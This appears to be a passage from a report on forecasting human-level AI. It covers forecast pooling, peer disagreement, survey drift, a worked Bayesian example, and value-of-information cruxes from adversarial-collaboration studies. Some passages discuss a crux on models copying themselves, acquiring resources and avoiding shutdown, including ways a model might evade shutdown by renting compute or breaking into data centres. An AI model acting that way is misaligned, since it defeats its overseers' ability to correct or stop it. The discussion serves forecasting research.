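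Tests on questions with known answers find little difference between the rules for combining forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) combined forecasts from three language models and got Brier scores of 0.194 with the geometric mean of odds and 0.197 with the median, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty. With ten AI forecasts per question, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) got 0.1140 from the mean and 0.1138 from the median, compared with 0.1182 from a single forecast. In human tournaments, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean. In theory, the geometric mean is better if forecasters are independent and well calibrated, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), but people forecasting human-level AI are not independent, and nobody can check their calibration. The mean is a sensible choice when the forecasters hold rival theories,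 as LeCun and Amodei do, and the median when a few careless answers are the main worry.

### Disagreement between equals

The pooling rules suit someone with no opinion of their own. Someone who has studied the evidence and arrived at a forecast of 20% has a harder problem when an equally well-informed person says 60%.

Kelly (2006) defines epistemic peers as people who are equals in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues, and who have seen the same evidence and arguments. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (Kelly, 2010), two people watch a horse race, and one is sure that horse A won, the other that horse B did. Many philosophers think that both should suspend judgement. This is the equal weight view, which Adam Elga defends and David Christensen finds attractive as a policy of "splitting the difference".

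The main argument for it is that neither spectator has any reason, apart from the disputed opinion itself, to think the other made the mistake. Elga adds that if people could favour their own view in every dispute, they could count up the disputes and conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking who had been right.

Kelly replies that the evidence still matters after people have compared opinions. Suppose the published test results support a 20% chance of HLMI by some date. One researcher reads them correctly, and a peer misreads them and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though the test results support the first researcher's number. If both had misread the results and said 80%, they could reasonably stay at 80% on the equal weight view because they agreed. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what a person should believe depends on both the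 original evidence and the opinions of peers.

Kelly seems right about what makes a belief reasonable, but his view is hard to act on, because the researcher who misread the results also feels sure of their reading. The two researchers can compare their reasoning step by step. If one of them multiplied wrongly or used a different definition of HLMI, the dispute should disappear. If they still disagree after checking everything they can, each has much more reason to move halfway toward the other's view.

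Identifying a peer is harder in AI than at a racecourse, where an eye test would be enough. Amodei and LeCun aren't peers under Kelly's definition, because Amodei has seen models that LeCun hasn't, and LeCun has spent far longer on other kinds of system. It is also easy to cheat by treating the disagreement itself as proof that the other person is a worse judge. Someone who assumes that anybody expecting AGI by 2030 must be naive can never be persuaded by such a person. It is fairer to judge people on evidence from outside the dispute, such as their accuracy on other questions. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

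The closest thing to real peers may be forecasters within a single organisation. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same place and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. That disagreement gives each of them good reason to be less confident.

A person can also defer too much to other people's forecasts. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is Tsvi's debate with Abram, and both are concerned about AI risk. Abram says his median date for superintelligence has depended on whom he talked to last. It was decades away after he talked to some colleagues and less than ten years away after he talked to others. If he already knew what each of them thought, hearing it again gave him almost no evidence, and only a new argument should have moved him.

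### Whose forecasts deserve more weight?

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares company leaders, AI researchers and three groups of forecasters, and concludes that each has different weaknesses. The same fact about a group can often be a reason to trust or distrust it.

Knowledge of AI should help people forecast its progress, and staff at AI companies know about models that nobody outside has seen. But forecasting is a different skill from research. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish good papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. People who work on a problem every day may also notice each advance and forget how many similar advances led nowhere.

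A strong forecasting record is evidence of good judgement, but that judgement may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using Metaculus's harder definition. The next year Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters. That may have made them better informed, or they may have chosen to study AI because they already expected a lot from it. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the 18-year gap.

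Company leaders have a financial interest in optimism. But they are also spending enormous sums on the assumption that they are right, and 80,000 Hours counts them among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. Sceptics can have interests too. For example, a professor's grants may depend on a rival approach. A financial interest should bring a forecast's likelihood ratio closer to 1, but company leaders' optimism would be evidence against AGI being near only if they were more optimistic when it was far away than when it was near. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. If the head of an AI company told investors that its models would need a new breakthrough, that should lower confidence in current methods considerably.

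Self-selection would make company staff optimistic whether or not they were right, especially if those who stop believing in AGI leave. But some staff joined because good evidence convinced them, just as most doctors believe in medicine for good reasons. Staff would be optimistic when they joined in either case, so it would be more useful to know how their views have changed since, including the views of those who left.

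None of these considerations justifies ignoring a group, and they seem to support weights of at most about two or three to one. Even weights in that range change the combined forecast more than the choice of formula does. In the example with forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, counting the most optimistic person twice raises the arithmetic mean from 28% to 36%, while counting the most doubtful person twice lowers it to 23%.

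80,000 Hours also argues that if 30% of experts said an aeroplane was going to explode, it would be wrong to dismiss the risk because the experts disagreed. This is good advice about whether to board, since missing a flight is much less bad than dying, but it doesn't help us judge whether the 30% are right.

### Should we expect the next survey to move earlier?

In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI has moved earlier with every new survey, from 2061 to 2042 overall. Adopting a still earlier date now, in the expectation that the next survey will give one, assumes that this drift is predictable. If it is, the surveyed researchers are making a mistake, because their probabilities should already include the changes they expect.

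A median date can move later just because time passes without HLMI, even if the forecasters made no mistake. The survey dates moved earlier, so either something surprised the researchers or different kinds of people answered.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for incoherent changes of mind. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives an event, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent person, total movement must on average equal the drop in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero once they know the answer. If they go from 50% to 80%, 40%, 90% and finally 100%, their movement is 0.51, about twice the expected 0.25.

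A person who went from 50% to 100% in five equal steps would have a movement of only 0.05. People who react too slowly produce records like this. But Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of very small movements can never prove that a person is incoherent, because it might be what usually happens when there are no surprises. No series of expected values, such as expected dates, can prove it either without information about the uncertainty behind those values. The same problem applies to a short list of survey medians.

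They also applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the drop in uncertainty would justify, which means the forecasters changed their minds too much on average. AI researchers may behave differently. Carlsmith describes people who became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out. If they had expected the better model, they should have worried earlier.

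The trend toward earlier forecasts may not continue. Metaculus' median for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five, but in the year to February 2026 the predicted date moved two years further into the future, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts' date has changed only three times, and the launch of ChatGPT probably explains most of the biggest change. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

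The one good reason to expect an earlier date from the next survey is that the latest one predates GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026. Readers who know about these developments can adjust their forecasts now, but shouldn't count them again when the next survey reflects them.

Any further adjustment should be partial. Suppose surveyed experts put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 40%, and a reader thinks the next survey's figure has a 60% chance of being 50% and a 40% chance of being 35%. The weighted average is 44%. If the reader would adopt the next figure whatever it was, their estimate today should be 44%. If the past trend is their only reason for those expectations, they should stay closer to 40%.

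### A complete example

Suppose a reader gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2042, then learns that AI Impacts' researchers gave it 50% on average.

In Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of researchers' probabilities for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%, or about 35 percentage points either side of the centre. If r is 0.2, the survey is only as informative as five independent answers, and its average has a typical error of 35/√5, or about 16 points. Not all 1,580 people answered the HLMI question, but even 500 answers would be as informative as about five independent ones.

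Next, the reader has to estimate what the survey would have shown in each case. Say the average would have been around 50% if HLMI will arrive by 2042 and around 30% if it won't. The actual result is exactly what the first case predicts, and is 20 points above what the second predicts. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is

e^(½ × (20/15.7)²) ≈ 2.3

This moves the reader from 20% to 36%.

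The reader also knows that company leaders predict human-level AI within a few years, and gives this a ratio of 1.2, since the leaders would probably say so anyway. LEAP's experts are more doubtful. Their answers imply about a 25% chance of AGI by 2042, although their definition leaves out physical work. The reader thinks such doubt is somewhat less likely if HLMI is coming, and gives it a ratio of 0.7 after allowing for its overlap with the survey. The odds are then

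(1/4) × 2.3 × 1.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of 32%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternatives | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 10% or 30% | 17% or 45% |
| Correlation between researchers' errors | 0.2 | 0.5 or 0.1 | 23% or 52% |
| Survey average if HLMI won't arrive by 2042 | 30% | 40% or 20% | 20% or 57% |
| Ratio for company leaders | 1.2 | 1 or 1.5 | 28% or 37% |
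| Ratio for LEAP's experts | 0.7 | 0.5 or 1 | 25% or 40% |

Treating the researchers as fully independent would turn a survey whose average answer was 50% into odds of more than 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 that HLMI will arrive by 2042.

Over these ranges, the result depends most on what researchers would have said if HLMI were not coming by 2042. Nobody has data on this, but the answer depends partly on what the reader already knows. Someone who has already taken the public test results into account has to compare a world where HLMI arrives by 2042 with one where it doesn't, given the same test results in both. Researchers would have given similar answers in both worlds, so 40% is more realistic than 30%, and the reader ends up back at 20%. Someone who knows little about AI can learn more from the survey, because they can also infer something about the test results from the researchers' answers. But if Alexander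 is right that researchers mostly report how hard a task sounds, they would have given the same answer in either world, and nobody should change their forecast because of the survey.

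## Which future observations would change the minds of people who disagree?

When forecasts can't settle a dispute about AI, each side can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change its view on a larger question. "Will AI agents finish month-long research projects by 2028?" may be a crux for someone who doubts that current methods can reach human level, but not for someone who is already sure of the answer or thinks such projects have little to do with human-level ability. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have developed ways to rate a crux before anyone knows the answer, and tested them on people who disagreed strongly about AI.

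### How far one person expects to move

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, rate a question by its value of information, or how far a person expects the answer to move their belief. In one of their examples, a person gives a 25% chance to U, the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They think a certain event, C, has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their belief in U will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average of those two numbers is 25%, as it has to be for a coherent person. The expected size of the move is

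0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

Percentage points work badly for very small probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimated risk, while a move from 15% to 18% is a modest adjustment, although it is thirty times larger in points. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use logarithms. This reconstruction of their formula reproduces their worked figures:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U|not-C), P(U))

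D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. It is zero if they are equal. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, and the weighted average is about 0.013.

That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of learning for certain whether U is true. For someone who thinks U is 25% likely, that value is 0.25 × log(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log(1/0.75), or 0.244. Resolving the crux is therefore about 5% as valuable as learning whether U is true.

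In another example, a sceptic gives U a 1% chance and a crux a 20% chance. The sceptic's forecast for U would rise to 3.4% if the crux happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't, an expected move of only about one percentage point. But learning how the crux turns out is worth 9.5% as much as learning for certain whether U will happen, because someone at 1% has little uncertainty to remove.

An alarming event can have a low value of information if nobody expects it. The typical sceptic in the study would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. They gave this about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

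### How far two people expect to converge

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. Write a and b for their present beliefs in U. Their disagreement is

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

D(a, b) is what the person at b could expect to gain in accuracy by switching to a, if a is right. D(b, a) is the same for the other person. A reconstruction that again matches the published figures is

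VOD = J(a, b) − [w × J(if C happens) + (1 − w) × J(if it doesn't)]

The weight w is the pair's combined probability for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. They should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative.

Rosenberg and colleagues work out how much two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael, would change their minds if METR or a similar evaluator concluded by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

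| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, present belief | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Their combined chance for the event is 22.2%, and the formula gives an expected fall in disagreement of just over 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as the gap falling from 22.7 to 21.5 points, apparently by reducing it by the same percentage. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives 21.7 points.

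Yael would account for nearly all of this convergence, since Blake's belief barely changes either way. But no coherent person can expect their own belief to fall on average, so by Yael's own probabilities the expected gap is still 22.7 points. By Blake's probabilities it is about 20.9, because Blake thinks the event is less likely and so expects Yael to become less worried. People who expect a question to narrow a gap therefore mostly expect the other person's belief to change.

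A better crux would change both people's estimates. Suppose an optimist gives a 60% chance that current methods can reach HLMI and a sceptic gives 15%. The optimist thinks it 70% likely that agents will complete month-long projects by a certain date, and the sceptic thinks it 30% likely. If agents succeed, the optimist's estimate for HLMI rises to 70% and the sceptic's to 30%. If they fail, the estimates fall to 37% and 9%. The gap between the two estimates, now 45 points, would shrink to 40 after a success or 28 after a failure. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance of success, so the expected gap is 34 points, about a quarter smaller than now. These numbers are invented to illustrate a good crux, which is an event that the two people predict differently and that each would treat as important evidence.

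### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. The organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well.

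Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions.

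The groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but even this small change was partly a response to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were beginning to discuss regulation, and three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason.

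Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because at the end each side described the other's best arguments much as that side did. The METR question was the best shared crux, but learning its answer would close only about 5% of the gap for the typical pair.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They hardly disagreed about feasibility. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. Anyone who thinks such a system is 90% likely to exist by 2100 must think it at least 90% likely to be possible in principle. The answers don't show whether participants thought current methods were enough,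 because 77 years leaves plenty of time for new ones.

The organisers chose people for their views on catastrophe, so this agreement isn't representative of opinion on feasibility either. Someone who agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible would have answered very differently.

The groups did disagree about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in putting systems to use. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work this century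 and still differ by four centuries on when it will displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

### A weak crux for catastrophe can be a strong one for feasibility

Some of the least informative questions in the study would be important in an argument about human-level AI. One was whether, by 2030, AI working alone would write at least five review articles in reputable journals and five of the most popular apps in Apple's store. Such a result would be good evidence that AI can do skilled work. But the question had no value of information for the median member of either group, since neither thought the result would make catastrophe more or less likely.

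The people most worried about catastrophe sometimes expected less progress in AI than sceptics did. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, while sceptics gave 20%. Sceptics also gave slightly higher odds on a question about AI coding. On robotics, however, sceptics gave 5% and the concerned group gave 20%.

If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year, that would greatly strengthen the case that machines can replace most human labour. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of this happening before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control AI.

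Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would respond to a change in superforecasters' views, and the concerned group to a change in the views of five well-known safety researchers. This is reasonable if those people will have seen good evidence, but it doesn't show what that evidence might be. Relying on their opinions can also push the groups apart. One concerned participant, whose forecast was 30%, would drop to 15% if the safety researchers became much less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the pair gave the researchers' opinions no weight and thought those opinions would probably not change. The pair's expected gap therefore grew from 30 to about 33 points.

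### Finding better questions

The institute also tried to collect cruxes by interviewing people separately. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) started from one distant outcome, human extinction from AI by 2100. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability of that outcome, and then for an event in the next few years that would change their estimate and that they thought was at least 10% likely. Each interviewee gave a new probability, assuming the event had happened, and then named a later event that would change it again. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with a probability attached to each step.

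McCaslin and colleagues turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions and had eight forecasters rate them. They compared 13 of these with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Learning the answer to a popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence would be only 0.14% as informative as knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. The figure was 6.3% for the best interview question, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively.

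The comparison is slightly unfair to the websites, since their users choose questions that interest them rather than questions that predict extinction. It also depends on eight people, who spent at most a minute on each forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened some questions to the public, which should show whether the ratings hold up in a larger group. The interviews would work just as well with "HLMI by 2040" or "current methods reach HLMI" at the end of the tree.

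*conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing the structure of another person's reasoning. If one forecaster breaks the path to human-level AI into four steps, a critic can put their own probabilities on the same steps. If three of the four numbers match, they can then argue about the fourth, or about whether the critic would have divided the path differently.

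### What the ratings leave out

The accuracy of a value-of-information estimate depends on how well people predict their own reactions. Participants in the adversarial collaboration estimated what they would believe if an event happened, and the researchers calculated what they should believe if it didn't. Nobody has yet compared most of these predictions with how people react once the outcomes are known. McCaslin and colleagues propose to do this after 2030.

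The study also asked about only one event at a time. Several events together might change people's minds much more than any one of them, or hardly more if they all reflect the same progress. People's starting estimates also partly explain why the shift by 2030 was small. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1%.

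The wording of the questions also caused problems. One participant wrote that forecasts about AI models pursuing certain goals depended so much on who was judging that they were "essentially meaningless". Even the best shared crux has this problem, because a model might avoid being shut down by renting computers from several companies and restarting its copies, or by breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder. A concerned person may picture the break-in while a sceptic pictures the rented computers, so they would be answering different questions. One sceptic objected that a model might meet the conditions "only barely".

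The problem gets worse when one side chooses the judges. Another question was whether experts picked by the concerned group would judge that there was a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend. A yes would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but it would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle now refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration" instead of its "potential and pitfalls". That change is fair, since the two groups held about the same views after eight weeks as they did at the start, but 22 people are too few to show that such collaborations never work.

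### Triggers for changing a forecast

In a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is a long way off should reconsider if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also suggest tracking time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They don't claim that any one measure is enough.

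An observation is a good crux only if people disagree about when it will happen, as they do about when AI agents will complete multi-week projects. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 4.7 doublings above the best 80% time horizon that METR had reported by May 2026. Agents would reach that horizon around the start of 2028 at the AI Futures Project's pace, but between 2038 and 2040 at the pace implied by the LEAP panel's median answers.

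Suppose the chance that such projects succeed by the end of 2028 is 70% on the AI Futures view and 10% on the LEAP view. Success would then favour the AI Futures view by seven to one, and failure would favour the LEAP view by three to one (90% against 30%). Either result would be useful evidence, and it would be available within about two years.

Someone would have to decide what counts, however, and METR's current tasks are too short and too tidy to settle the question. A fair test might use 50 real software projects that would each take an experienced employee at least two weeks. Reviewers would judge whether the results were good enough to use, without knowing which were done by AI. If agents succeeded at 40 of them, people who expect AGI after 2050 would have to explain why similar systems couldn't soon do most other office work. They might reasonably answer that software is unusually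 easy to check, so they should say in advance which kinds of work they would find more convincing.

The automation of AI research is also a marker in the AI Futures Project's scenario. When the group graded the scenario, it found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. Even at that slower pace, AI would have taken over AI research by the middle of 2029. If the research still depends on people in 2030, that would be strong evidence against the scenario but only weak evidence against human-level AI by 2050.

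AI could reach RAND's threshold of half sooner, but that might be weaker evidence. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude "leads" would pass 50% early in 2027 if it kept rising at its recent rate. If AI really did half of the work almost instantly, research would go about twice as fast, and models should improve visibly faster. Sceptics would have little reason to change their minds if a company reported 60% automation while its models kept improving at the old rate, because either the remaining human work would be limiting progress or new ideas would be getting harder to find.

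Both of RAND's triggers would make people expect AGI sooner. A stall in progress despite much more compute would be evidence that it is further away. Suppose the largest training runs grew at least tenfold over two years, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by fewer than ten points, when the recent trend implies about 28. If progress on unfamiliar tasks also slowed, people who base their forecasts on scaling would have to become much less confident in current methods. Outsiders could check this only if companies disclosed how much compute they had used.

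Comparing an AI system with new employees over three months would test whether it can learn on the job. If it succeeded by using notes and ordinary software, that would count in favour of current methods. If it succeeded because researchers had found a new way for networks to learn, human-level AI would look closer, but the people who said that a new idea was needed would have been right.

Two sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also said they would reconsider their view of AI progress if AI could train on sensory data in ways similar to how people learn. They expected limited gains from training on text.

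| Observation | Who would move, and which way | Which claim it concerns | When it could be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete real multi-week software projects unaided | People who expect AGI after 2050 move earlier; if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, AI Futures and others with early dates move later | Mainly the date, and to some extent current methods | By the end of 2028 |
| AI does more than half of AI research, and models improve faster as a result | People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development move earlier | Mainly the date | The share perhaps in 2027, the faster pace a year or two later |
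| Abilities stall although training compute keeps growing | Amodei and others who trust scaling become much more doubtful; people who share LeCun's view hardly move | Current methods, and the date to a lesser extent | Around the end of 2028 |
| A system learns an unfamiliar job as well as new employees do | People who think this ability is missing become more confident | The date; also current methods, if nobody needed a new fundamental idea | Within months of starting a trial |
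| AI learns from sight, sound and touch about as efficiently as a child | Sceptics who expect little more from text move earlier | The date; also current methods, if the same kind of network is enough | No clear date |
| Researchers find that thought depends on a process no computer can reproduce | People who expect brain emulation to work become much less confident | Feasibility in principle, for ordinary computers | No clear date |

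Only the observation in the last row should lower anyone's confidence that an ordinary computer could in principle match human ability. People who think human-level AI is impossible could also change their minds before anyone builds it. An independent group could set the constantly renewed tasks that Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail, and publish the results for machines and people each year.
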